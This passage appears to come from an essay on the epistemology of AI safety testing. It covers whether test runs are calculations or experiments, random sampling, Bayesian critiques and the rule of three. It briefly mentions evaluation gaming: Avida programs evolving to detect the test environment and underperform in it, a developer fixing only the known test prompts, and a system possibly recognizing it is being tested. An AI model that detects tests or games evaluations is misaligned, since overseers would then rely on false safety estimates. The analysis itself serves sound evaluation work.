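The million integers in the earlier example aren't claims about anything else, and adding them up is plainly not an experiment. A test run of an AI system, though, can support two different claims. It is a calculation when used to support the mathematical claim that a certain function, given this prompt and this seed, has this output. It is also an observation when used to support the empirical claim that the company's chatbot answers this prompt in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer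 Science* notes that many questions about programs have counterparts in the philosophy of both mathematics and the empirical sciences.

Hardware faults count differently under the two readings. Suppose a faulty chip corrupts a number halfway through, and the chatbot gives harmful instructions that it would otherwise have refused to give. Someone who wants to know the value of the function should discard this result, but someone testing the service should count it as a failure, because a customer would have received those instructions. The experimental reading is better when a test is meant to inform a decision about releasing or using a product, because that decision depends on the empirical claim. A researcher who downloads a model to study the function is closer to calculating.

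### How much of the deployed system is written down?

Treating the run as a calculation also requires a complete list of premises. For a commercial chatbot, the list must include the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), any filters on the outputs, and the tools. The developer can write down much of this. But a search tool returns whatever is on the web at that moment, and what a user types next depends on the last answer. Even at temperature 0, outputs can vary with how the servers batch requests, so a strict deduction would need a premise about what other customers were sending at the time.

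The fact that all these things have definite values, whether or not anyone has recorded them, isn't enough to make the run a calculation. Beisbart points out that in a deterministic world the set-up, the surroundings and the laws of nature would fix the outcome of every experiment, even the undisputed ones. He therefore asks only whether the result follows from the assumptions people make in order to run the study.

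Missing premises aren't always a reason to call the run an experiment. If a researcher runs a model without tools on a single machine, with a fixed seed and a rule-based grader, every premise is stored on that machine. The case for calling the run an experiment then depends entirely on the weights being part of the system under study.

### Does it matter that nobody can do the deduction?

Beisbart and Norton argue, correctly, that a deduction is still a deduction even if no human can grasp the whole of it, because an argument only has to be a sequence of propositions that obeys the rules of logic. The case for calling a run on random inputs an experiment therefore shouldn't rely on the difficulty of the arithmetic.

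Whether a run counts as an experiment or a calculation shouldn't depend on whether its results are surprising. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, observes that knowing a model's starting state and all its rules doesn't mean knowing its later states. Her best example is Avida, a simulation in which small self-copying programs compete for computing time. The researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that had improved. The population kept improving anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test environment's inputs and perform worse on them. Nobody expected this, though it followed from rules that people had written.

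Beisbart considers the objection that the results of a simulation follow from its assumptions only in principle. He replies that scientists trust the output because they trust the assumptions, and that this trust can carry over to the output only if the assumptions entail it. This is convincing for simulated stars, but a tester believes in a failure rate of 0.4% because they saw the outputs and counted the failures, not because they already had good reason to trust the weights. So the deduction may exist, but it doesn't justify the tester's belief.

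A developer who could do the deduction for all prompts at once wouldn't need a sample, so being unable to do it matters in practice. Symons and Horner (2014) argue that scientific software often has so many conditional branches that people can't characterize its errors in the usual way. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁵⁰ paths (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵), and checking a million of them per second would take more than 35 years. The arithmetic inside a language model contains few such branches, so this argument applies better to the software around it. For the model itself, the obstacles are the number of possible prompts and the lack of an exact definition of failure.

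The lack of a definition would remain even with unlimited computing power. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio argue that formal verification, in which people prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification, can't prove that the program behaves as its makers intended. James Fetzer went further and attacked the whole idea of verifying programs. Paulson (2025) disputes Fetzer's view in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. A sampled AI test doesn't depend on that dispute. When a human grader decides whether an answer is harmful, the verdict doesn't follow from the model's weights, so the tester has to ask the grader. Testing this way can't provide certainty. Tichy (1998), who wanted computer scientists to experiment more, concedes that no number of experiments provides absolute proof, and recommends them for testing theories and for exploration.

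### Real systems in simulated surroundings

Many tests put a real AI system in a programmed environment. Neither "experiment" nor "calculation" describes the whole of such a test, so it is more useful to ask which parts people assumed and which they found out. The table applies Beisbart and Norton's distinction to four cases they did not consider.

| Test | What the testers assume | What they find out by running the system |
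|---|---|---|
| A chat model answers logged prompts | The weight of each log entry, the grading rule, and that the tested version and settings match the ones in use | How the model answers the sampled prompts |
| An agent uses simulated tools | What each tool returns, including its errors and delays, and which actions are possible | Which tool calls the agent makes after receiving those returns |
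| A model talks to simulated users | That the simulated users want, write and persist as real people do | How the model responds to these users over a conversation |
| Driving software runs in a simulated street | The car's physics, the sensor signals, the behaviour of other road users, and how often each situation occurs | Which steering and braking commands the software gives for those signals |

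Only the last column contains discoveries. The failure rate for the whole log is then inferred from the sampled answers, much as Millikan generalized from a few electrons to all electrons.

In the driving test, the result that people care about mixes both kinds of knowledge. Suppose that a simulated pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), and that the software commands full braking after 0.4 seconds. The car's stopping distance is

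d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. If the programmer assumed a dry road with a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car stops after 5.6 + 12.25 metres, or about 17.9, and the simulator records a success. With 5 m/s², as on a slippery road, it needs 25.2 metres and hits the pedestrian. The testers discovered the delay of 0.4 seconds. They assumed the grip of the road, and "no collision" follows from the two together.

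This affects what the test can refute. Beisbart argues that a simulation alone can't refute the assumptions that went into it. Running the software on a million simulated streets therefore can't show that the programmer was wrong about the grip of a wet road. But a single run can refute the claim that the software always brakes within 0.3 seconds. Beisbart also suggests that a simulation can *model* a possible experiment, which fits this case well, because the testers perform a real experiment on the software and use its results in a modelled experiment on a car. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio note that even the designers of the most advanced autonomous robots can hardly predict how the robots will behave, especially when they interact with the physical world. This is a good reason to run the driving software instead of reasoning about it, although the simulated street leaves out the physical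 world.

Simulated users complicate the division between what testers assume and what they discover, because another language model often plays the user. Nobody wrote down that model's probabilities, so testers can't know its messages in advance any more than they can know the replies. They therefore discover how the two models behave together. But they still have to assume that people behave like the simulated user, and that assumption is harder to inspect than a list of written rules.

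### Are experiments better evidence than simulations?

If Parke is right, a sampled test does not deserve more trust than a simulation just because it is partly an experiment. She distinguishes the *object* that scientists study from the *target* they want to learn about, and argues that a study's value depends on how well the object captures the features of the target that matter for the question.

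Her main example is Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria, which began in 1988 with twelve populations descended from a single cell of *E. coli*. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rates of three populations had risen about a hundredfold, and the researchers inferred that the same mechanism might operate in related bacteria in nature. They also saw the average cell size increase in sudden steps, and suggested that a similar process might explain sudden changes in the fossil record. The inference to related bacteria relies on their biological similarity to *E. coli*, while the inference to fossils relies on similar conditions of evolution in organisms that may have been nothing like bacteria. We can't judge how good either inference is just by calling the work an experiment. Likewise, a chatbot's answers to 1,000 logged prompts may support one conclusion about the rest of the log and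 another about next year's customers, but each needs its own support.

Parke thinks that experiments are sometimes better than simulations. When scientists know little about the target, she thinks a physical sample of it, or something close to it, is often the best starting point. For a new combination of drugs, it makes sense to trust tests on mice or human volunteers more than a computer simulation of the body. But chemists know enough about molecular bonds to calculate how the bond angle changes when one atom replaces another, so they would learn nothing more from doing the experiment.

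By this standard, testers are right to run the actual model, because nobody has a theory that predicts its answers well enough to replace it. Simulated tools can be as good as real ones where the rules are known. A programmer can reproduce a calculator exactly and a simple file system almost exactly. Simulated users are more like the new drugs, because nobody knows the rules by which an angry or frightened person decides what to type. Conversations with real people are therefore usually better evidence of how the model will treat them.

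## Does choosing the tests at random add evidence?

Suppose two testers end up with the same 1,000 prompts from a company's log, the same answers from the chatbot and the same four failures. The first tester drew the prompts at random, while the second got them from the developer, who picked them. Most people would trust the first result more, but statisticians have long disagreed about whether they should.

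Choosing the prompts at random can only add evidence about the prompts that nobody ran, since both testers have already read the answers to the 1,000 that were run.

### Error bounds without a model of the system

The classic argument for random selection is in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Neyman criticised a sample that two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, had taken from Italy's 1921 census before the authorities destroyed the original sheets. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven "controls", such as the birth rate, matched the national averages. The controls matched, but the averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly with the national ones, and the frequency distributions agreed even less well.

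Neyman traced the trouble to the assumption that income varies linearly with the birth rate. Anyone who estimates average income from districts matched on the birth rate has to make this assumption. Neyman had figures for all the districts, and when he plotted income against the birth rate, the relationship was far from linear. Investigators who have only the sample can't check the assumption without the large survey they were trying to avoid.

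With random selection, a tester can rely on a fact about how the tests were chosen instead of the premise about the population. If every draw is equally likely to land on any entry in the log, the number of failures in 1,000 independent draws follows a binomial distribution that depends only on the failure rate F. The distribution is the same whether the failing prompts are all in Finnish, all come from one customer, or are scattered through the log with no apparent pattern. The tester can therefore calculate how probable four failures would be for every possible F, and can state an interval using a rule whose intervals miss F at most 5% of the time, whatever the log contains.

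Neyman called these confidence intervals, and he called a sampling method representative only if it made them possible "irrespectively of the unknown properties of the population". Statisticians now call this approach *design-based*, because the probabilities come from the sampling design and the population stays fixed. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, credits Neyman with laying its foundations. The guarantee applies to the rule and not to any one interval. Neyman says that some intervals will be wrong, and that we know only how often in the long run.

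Neyman recommended that investigators use what they already knew about a population to divide it into groups, or strata, and then draw at random within each. For the best precision, the number of draws from a stratum should be proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. Suppose that a tenth of the log consists of medical questions, and that the tester expects the chatbot to fail on 3% of those and on 0.1% of the rest. Neyman's rule gives the medical questions 375 of the 1,000 draws, instead of the 100 they would get in proportion to their share of the log. After weighting each stratum by its true share, the tester gets a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 1,900 draws to be as precise.

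If the tester guesses the two rates wrongly, the estimate is less precise but still right on average. This is the main advantage of random sampling over the Italian method, where a wrong belief about the population biased the answer.

### What ten million self-selected records are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the error of any sample, random or not. Let N be the number of records in the population, n the number in the sample, and f = n/N the share sampled. Then

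sample average − population average = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation, across all N records, between the outcome and being in the sample. If failures are less likely than other records to be sampled, ρ is negative and the sample average is too low.

The formula is an algebraic identity that needs no assumption about probability, so the two testers with the same 1,000 prompts have made exactly the same error. They differ in what they can reasonably believe about ρ. Under simple random sampling, the typical size of ρ is about 1/√N, or 0.00003 for a population of a billion. There is no such limit on ρ when somebody picks the prompts or when they come from users who volunteer.

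Suppose that a chatbot has had a billion conversations and that users have sent in 10 million of them, with a correlation of 0.005 between the outcome and being sent in. Meng measures the damage by asking how large a simple random sample would have the same expected squared error:

n_eff ≈ f/(1 − f) · 1/ρ² = (0.01/0.99) · 40,000 ≈ 404

So the 10 million records give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election, where he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey. At that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million voters, about 1% of those eligible, also give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would.

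If half of the billion conversations had the outcome in question, the estimate from the 10 million records would be off by 2.5 percentage points. A tester who treated the records as a random sample would report a standard error of 0.016 points, so the true value would lie more than 150 standard errors from the estimate. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which having more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

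For rare failures, a correlation of 0.005 is stronger than it sounds. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.4%. If ρ is −0.005, the recorded rate is 0.086%, which means users send in failed conversations only about a fifth as often as the others. Selection this heavy is plausible if people tend to close the window after a bad answer.

A tester can't calculate ρ from the sample alone, because it contains nobody who stayed out of it. Meng could calculate ρ for the 2016 election only because the votes were counted afterwards, and nobody has counted all the failures in a billion conversations. A tester with a self-selected sample therefore needs some reason from outside the sample to believe that ρ is tiny. Drawing the sample at random provides that reason, because it makes a large ρ very improbable, though an unlucky draw is still possible.

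### Two complaints about the plain average

In 1987, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan published a paper titled *Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound*. It was about the integrals that Bayesian statisticians have to calculate, and it covered the simplest case, a function of one variable.

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them using the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis. A strict Bayesian also accepts that the likelihood contains all the information in the data, which Ritov, Bickel and colleagues call the strong likelihood principle. A Bayesian who holds this view can make two objections to a Monte Carlo average. The earlier estimate of π/4, the average height of the curve √(1 − x²), illustrates both.

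A Monte Carlo estimate depends on the distribution the points were drawn from, even when the points and the curve's heights there are the same. Suppose the points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, where the curve has heights of about 0.980, 0.866 and 0.436. If they came from a uniform distribution, the estimate is the plain average, 0.761. If they came from a distribution with density 1.5 − x, which favours small values, the user has to divide each height by the density at that point before averaging, and gets 0.782. To a Bayesian, this makes no sense, because the user knows the same three heights of the same curve in both cases, and the answer shouldn't depend on which other points might have come up.

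The plain average also doesn't take into account where the points fell. If two random numbers land at 0.500 and 0.501, the second height adds almost no information, yet it counts as much as any other. For this curve, ten evenly spaced points work better than a thousand random ones. Points at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 give an average of 0.7881, which is 0.0027 too high, while both of Beisbart and Norton's runs with 1,000 random points were off by about 0.0105.

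*Bayesian quadrature* is the method that answers both complaints. The user begins with a probability distribution over the possible curves, usually a *Gaussian process*, which specifies how strongly the heights at any two points are correlated. After seeing some heights, the user updates this distribution and calculates what it implies for the average. If the prior mean is zero, the estimate is

Σ wᵢ · f(xᵢ), with weights w = K⁻¹z

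where K is the table of prior covariances between the heights at the chosen points, and z lists the covariance of each height with the average the user wants. Two points that almost coincide share roughly the weight of one. The distribution that produced the points doesn't appear anywhere, so the user can place them wherever they will reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

Owen (2019), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Monte Carlo*, sees a role for such methods but expects them to face strong competition. One reason is the amount of computation they need. With n points, methods that use Gaussian processes commonly take a number of steps proportional to n³, which is a billion for 1,000 points and 10¹⁵ for 100,000. Another reason is that the central limit theorem works so well. It lets someone with only a random sample estimate the error from the spread of the sampled values, without having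 to describe the function's shape.

Both complaints seem right for the quarter-circle, because we know that the curve is smooth and the choice of points carries no information about it. Whether they also hold for a chatbot depends on how much the tester knows about p(x), the probability that prompt x produces a failure.

### Twenty dimensions, and then prompts

Evenly spaced points become impractical when there are many variables. Ten points are enough for a rough average over one variable, but ten values for each of 20 variables make a grid of 10²⁰ points, and a computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. The standard error of a Monte Carlo estimate is σ/√n regardless of the number of variables, so a million random points reduce it to a thousandth of σ, although σ may be larger when there are more variables.

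Bayesian quadrature needs the height at one point to be informative about the heights nearby, even though it doesn't need a full grid. In 20 dimensions, hardly any points are nearby. A cube-shaped neighbourhood with a tenth of the volume of a unit cube has sides of 0.1^(1/20), or about 0.89, so it covers almost nine tenths of the range of every variable.

Prompts are worse, because they don't come with coordinates. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" look similar, but a chatbot may treat them quite differently. Testers can convert prompts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then fit a Gaussian process to those numbers. But they would have to assume that the failure rate changes smoothly with meaning, which is the sort of assumption that proved wrong for Gini and Galvani. It would be safer to use the same numbers to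 define strata and then draw at random within them. Bayesian quadrature has a real advantage over random sampling only where testers can defend the smoothness assumption, and they have no obvious way to defend it for prompts.

### The dispute over randomized trials

Philosophers have mostly argued about randomization in connection with medical trials. Trials use chance to decide which patients get the treatment, so that researchers can compare two groups, while sampling uses it to choose which cases to observe, so that researchers can generalize to the rest. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe randomization as the key idea behind both, and the main objection to randomizing trials also applies to sampling.

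Peter Urbach criticized the usual case for randomized trials in 1985 and proposed a Bayesian approach to design instead. John Worrall made a similar criticism in a 2002 paper and in a 2007 follow-up, *Why There's No Cause to Randomize*. Worrall notes that patients differ in indefinitely many ways that might affect their recovery. Even if each factor has only a small chance of being unbalanced between the groups, the chance that *some* factor is unbalanced may, for all anyone knows, be high.

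Senn (2012), in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, replies that researchers are interested in only one variable, the outcome, and that the other factors matter only through their combined effect on it. Senn (2013) agrees with Worrall that randomized trials can't meet all our needs for evidence, but thinks Worrall's two papers go too far.

Senn's reply is convincing for sampling as well. Suppose that prompts have 100 independent features, such as length, language and topic, and that each has a 5% chance of being clearly over- or under-represented in a random sample. The probability that at least one is out of balance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, so Worrall is right that some imbalance is almost certain. But the tester wants to know F, and the interval for F still fails to contain it in only 5% of samples, because the binomial calculation already accounts for every way in which a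 random sample can be unrepresentative. Worrall's argument refutes the claim that randomization *guarantees* balance, but Neyman claimed only to control how often the intervals are wrong.

### When the selection probabilities matter

The replies so far rely on long-run error rates, which a Bayesian may not care about. In *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory* (1997), James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov argue that ignoring the selection probabilities can also lead to bad estimates.

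Suppose a tester samples from a log of 10,000 prompts, selecting each prompt x with a known probability π(x). This probability is 0.9 for the half of the prompts that a filter flags as risky and 0.1 for the other half. The chatbot fails on 6% of the flagged prompts and 1% of the others, so the true failure rate is 3.5%. A typical sample contains 4,500 flagged prompts, with 270 failures, and 500 others, with 5 failures.

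| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (270 + 5) / 5,000 | 5.5% |
| Weighted by 1/π(x) | (270/0.9 + 5/0.1) / 10,000 | 3.5% |

The weighted estimate is right because each selected prompt also represents similar prompts that the tester was likely to miss. But a Bayesian may have trouble justifying the weighting. Each selected prompt multiplies the likelihood by π(x) for being selected, and by p(x) if the result is a failure or 1 − p(x) if it is a success. Since π(x) is known and doesn't involve p(x), it drops out. Someone whose prior beliefs about p(x) are unrelated to π(x) will therefore ignore the selection probabilities, and may arrive at an estimate close to 5.5%.

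In this small example, the Bayesian can fix the problem by estimating a separate failure rate for each value of π(x) and combining them. But Robins and Ritov have in mind cases with so many variables that the sample contains little information about p(x) in most places. They prove that in such cases an estimator of the population mean must use the selection probabilities to be *uniformly consistent*, which means roughly that a large enough sample brings it close to the truth however complicated p(x) is. The economist Chris Sims wrote a Bayesian response to a version of the example, and Robins and Wasserman (2012) answered him in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*.

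A Bayesian can accept the theorem and let beliefs about p(x) depend on π(x). This is sensible, since whoever set the selection probabilities may have known something about where the failures are. But then the way the sample arose is part of the evidence, and the first complaint about Monte Carlo no longer applies. Unlike the density used to pick points on a quarter-circle, which carries no information about the curve, the probability that somebody picks a prompt may well carry information about whether the chatbot fails on it.

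When every prompt has the same chance of selection, the weights are equal, so the plain average is the right one to use. This is a practical reason to prefer a simple random sample to one chosen by a complicated method that nobody recorded.

### Samples that nobody can prepare for

A grocer who puts the best apples on top misleads customers only because they look at the top layer, which is a bad sample of the container. *Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (2020) uses this example to explain why statisticians choose samples with random numbers instead of relying on any single layer.

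A developer who knows which prompts the tester will use is in the grocer's position. Suppose that the log has a million entries, that the chatbot fails on 0.4% of them, and that the developer has time to correct its behaviour on 1,000 prompts. If these are the 1,000 test prompts, the test finds no failures, but the chatbot is hardly any safer. If the tester draws the prompts only after the developer has frozen the model, on average just one test prompt will be among the 1,000 that the developer corrected. The developer can then halve the expected number of failures in the test only by removing half of the failures in the log.

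To keep the developer from predicting the tests, the random numbers must be unpredictable, which a Monte Carlo calculation doesn't require. If they come from a pseudo-random generator with a published seed, anyone can work out in advance which prompts the tester will run. The tester has to keep the seed secret until the developer has frozen the model, or take it from something like a public lottery held afterwards. The system may still recognize that it is being tested, which is a separate problem.

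A tester who wants a good result can also cheat by drawing several samples and reporting only the best one. If the true failure rate is 0.4%, a sample of 1,000 has about a 9% chance of containing at most one failure. With 20 such samples, the chance that at least one of them does is about 85%. Using a lottery number to choose the sample also prevents this, provided the tester has announced beforehand how the number will determine the sample.

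In *Fisher's game with the devil*, Senn (2014) argues that even a Bayesian statistician should accept that randomization is necessary in certain medical trials where blinding matters, meaning that people must not know who receives which treatment. If doctors or patients can guess the next allocation from a pattern, they are no longer blind.

### Which benefits survive a Bayesian analysis?

The prominent Bayesian Dennis Lindley thought it was wise for experimenters to randomize in practice, because it helps keep unrecognized factors from producing the result, but that they shouldn't use the randomization in the analysis. *In Defense of Randomization* reports that he also opposed selecting samples at random. In *Role of Randomization in Bayesian Analysis*, Ghosh (2005) found that Bayesians were moving towards a much smaller role for randomization, though he thought more work was needed on sample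 surveys.

Other Bayesians have defended randomization. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) begin *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* by saying that a naive use of personal probability quickly makes randomization look worthless, and that this conclusion is wrong. Kadane (2008) denies that Bayesianism and randomization are incompatible. One reason Kadane and Seidenfeld give is that people run some experiments to convince others. Leonard Savage had already suggested that randomization is needed because of "the imperfection of actual people" and perhaps because an investigation usually concerns more than one person.

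The example of the two testers with identical lists shows that the benefit of random selection follows from Bayes' theorem itself. Suppose the failure rate is either 0.4% or 4%. In a random sample of 1,000 tests, the probability of exactly four failures is about 0.2 if the rate is 0.4% and about 2 × 10⁻¹³ if it is 4%. The likelihood ratio therefore favours the lower rate by more than 800 billion to one.

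The second tester has to consider how the developer might have chosen the prompts. Suppose this tester thinks that, if the rate were 4%, there would be a 10% chance that the developer had trimmed the list to look like a random sample from a log with a rate of 0.4%. Then the probability of four failures at the higher rate is about 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is only about 10. Both testers have the same inputs and outputs, but the likelihood is the probability of getting *this list with these results*, which depends on how someone chose the prompts. The calculation doesn't use long-run error rates, so a strict Bayesian should accept it.

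*Arguments for Randomizing* (1983), by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, reaches much the same conclusion without supposing that anyone is dishonest. Suppes imagines betting on the contents of an urn after twelve draws, and can hardly imagine a sophisticated bettor who wouldn't insist on having the balls mixed first. Without mixing, he couldn't use the standard likelihood function, because the probability of each draw would depend on where the balls lay, and he would have to assign probabilities to many possible arrangements. Similarly, drawing log entries at random saves a tester from having to form beliefs about how the log's order relates to failures, which would be necessary if the tester took the first 1,000 entries.

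The Bayesian needs only a selection that is unrelated to the failures. Taking every thousandth entry would be enough if the tester were sure that the log had no relevant pattern. The advantage of a random draw is that other people can verify it by checking the procedure, even if they disagree about the log, the chatbot and the developer's honesty.

Choosing the tests at random doesn't justify ignoring what the sample looks like. Suppose that 10% of the log is medical questions but only 80 of the 1,000 random prompts are medical. The tester can see the shortfall and knows that the chatbot fails more often on medical questions. The 95% guarantee is an average over all the samples that might have been drawn, and most of those would have contained more medical questions than this one. Bayesians and many other statisticians would give the medical prompts more weight. The shortfall couldn't have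 arisen if the tester had followed Neyman's advice and stratified the log beforehand.

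## How much does a run of tests without a failure show?

If none of the 1,000 prompts from the company's log had produced a failure, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the tester knew for certain that the chatbot never fails. A sample of 1,000 prompts can't establish that, so a run without failures needs a different calculation.

### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p and the draws are independent, one test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

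(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. Kaur's paper is a preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company.

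For the 1,000 logged prompts, the bound is 0.30%. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, so a model that passes them all has a failure rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, and a clean run on it gives a bound of 0.14%, or about 1 in 701. (As with many benchmarks, the larger population behind these questions is only assumed.)

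If the failure rate were above the bound, a run without a failure would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. As with Neyman's intervals, this doesn't mean the rate is 95% likely to be below the bound. Rates well below the bound can still be worrying, and systems with such rates often pass. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gets through 520 tests without a failure 59% of the time, since 0.999⁵²⁰ is about 0.594.

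| True failure rate | Passes 520 tests | Passes 2,100 tests | Passes 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

If a system fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a tester needs 2,995 tests to reduce the chance of seeing no failures from 59% to 5%. At a million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 failures daily.

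### Weighing one rate against another

An upper bound doesn't say how far a clean run should change anyone's mind. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio that compares a feared rate p with a lower, acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction between 0 and 1. After n clean tests the ratio is

Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]ⁿ

The tester multiplies the earlier odds of the feared rate by Λ to get the new odds. Kaur usually sets r to one half, on the grounds that a 50% reduction in harm is what safety reports most commonly claim. To bring Λ down to some target τ, the tester needs about

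n ≈ −ln τ / ( p · (1 − r) )

clean tests. To halve the odds of the feared rate, τ has to be 0.5. This takes 138 prompts if the feared rate is 1%, and 13,862 if it is 0.01%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts and a feared rate of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still give the feared rate a probability of about 44%.

The right target for Λ depends on the stakes. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs Λ to fall to 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts at a feared rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Kaur assumes a practical limit of 100,000 prompts per test, though a tester with a cheap automatic grader might well exceed it. A clean run of 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds if the feared rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

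Finding out whether one model is safer than another takes more prompts, because both failure rates are unknown. Kaur calculates that if one model fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains exactly one failure. The likelihood ratio for one failure in n tests is

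Λ₁ = (1/r) · [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]ⁿ⁻¹

For 520 prompts, a feared rate of 0.1% and r = ½, one failure favours the feared rate by 1.54 to 1, while a clean run favours the acceptable rate by only 1.30 to 1. The two results are equally strong when the feared rate is about

ln(1/r) / ( 2n · (1 − r) )

which is 0.13%, or 1 in 750, for 520 prompts. Below this *crossing rate*, one failure outweighs a clean sheet. Above it, the clean sheet is the stronger evidence, and Kaur uses this to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless.

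This part of the answer is weaker than it looks. As Kaur notes, once the feared rate is more than twice the crossing rate, a single failure is evidence for the acceptable rate. On average, 520 tests would produce about five failures at a feared rate of 1% and between two and three at the acceptable rate, so one failure fits the acceptable rate better, and no failures favours it even more strongly. Kaur's finding that a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure at this rate therefore compares two results that both favour the acceptable rate. A better defence of benchmarks is that 520 prompts without a failure are strong evidence against a rate of 1%.

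### When the rival is a rate of zero

The tester may want to compare the feared rate with a failure rate of zero. Setting r to 0 reduces the formula to Λ = (1 − p)ⁿ, and the tester needs half as many prompts as when the rival rate is half the feared rate. If the rival rate is nine tenths of the feared rate, the tester needs about five times as many prompts as when it is half.

| Rival rate | Clean prompts to halve the odds of 1% | Clean prompts to halve the odds of 0.01% | Effect of one failure when the feared rate is far below 1/n |
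|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 69 | 6,932 | Rules out the rival |
| Half the feared rate | 138 | 13,862 | Almost doubles the odds of the feared rate |
| Nine tenths of the feared rate | 687 | 69,309 | Raises those odds by about 11% |

So saying that a clean run "halved the odds" of a dangerous failure rate means little unless the tester also says which rival rate it was compared with. The crossing rate depends on the rival rate too. If the rival rate is zero, there is no crossing rate, because a single genuine failure refutes a rate of zero however many tests the system has passed.

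A rate of exactly zero is believable for some simple programs, but rarely for a language model. At a temperature of 1, the model gives every possible output a nonzero probability, so the rate can be exactly zero only if other software blocks every harmful output. The smaller sample sizes in the first row are therefore rarely right for a chatbot.

### Even odds of another run as long

Instead of comparing two rates, a Bayesian can spread belief over all of them. The simplest choice is a *uniform prior*, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable before the test. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate is at most b is

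1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹

This is the earlier calculation with one extra test, so the 95% bound for 520 prompts hardly changes. But a tester who accepts the prior can now say that the rate is 95% likely to be below 0.57%.

People may not want to accept a uniform prior, because it gives a probability of only 0.1% to failure rates below 1 in 1,000. That is very pessimistic about a product that engineers have spent months making safe. After 520 clean tests the probability rises to 41%, but someone who thought such a low rate likely before the tests would end up with a much higher probability.

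The same prior also gives the probability that the next m tests will all pass:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 520 tests without a failure, the chance that the next test fails is 1 in 522. The chance that the next 520 tests all pass is 521/1,041, or almost exactly one half.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the corresponding result for software that runs continuously. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and treated all rates as equally probable. If the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

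t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After software has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one, but only a 1 in 11 chance that it will run for another 10,000. Establishing an even chance of a billion hours without a failure requires first observing a billion hours without one.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, so they also ask what an observer would need to believe before the test. In one of their examples, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a test of 1,000 hours. An observer who is satisfied after the test must already have put that chance at 45.8% before it. The test added only about four percentage points, so nearly all of the observer's confidence predated the test, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that this earlier confidence needs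 a scientific basis.

### Software that must almost never fail

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. The most often quoted requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system with that failure rate fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years.

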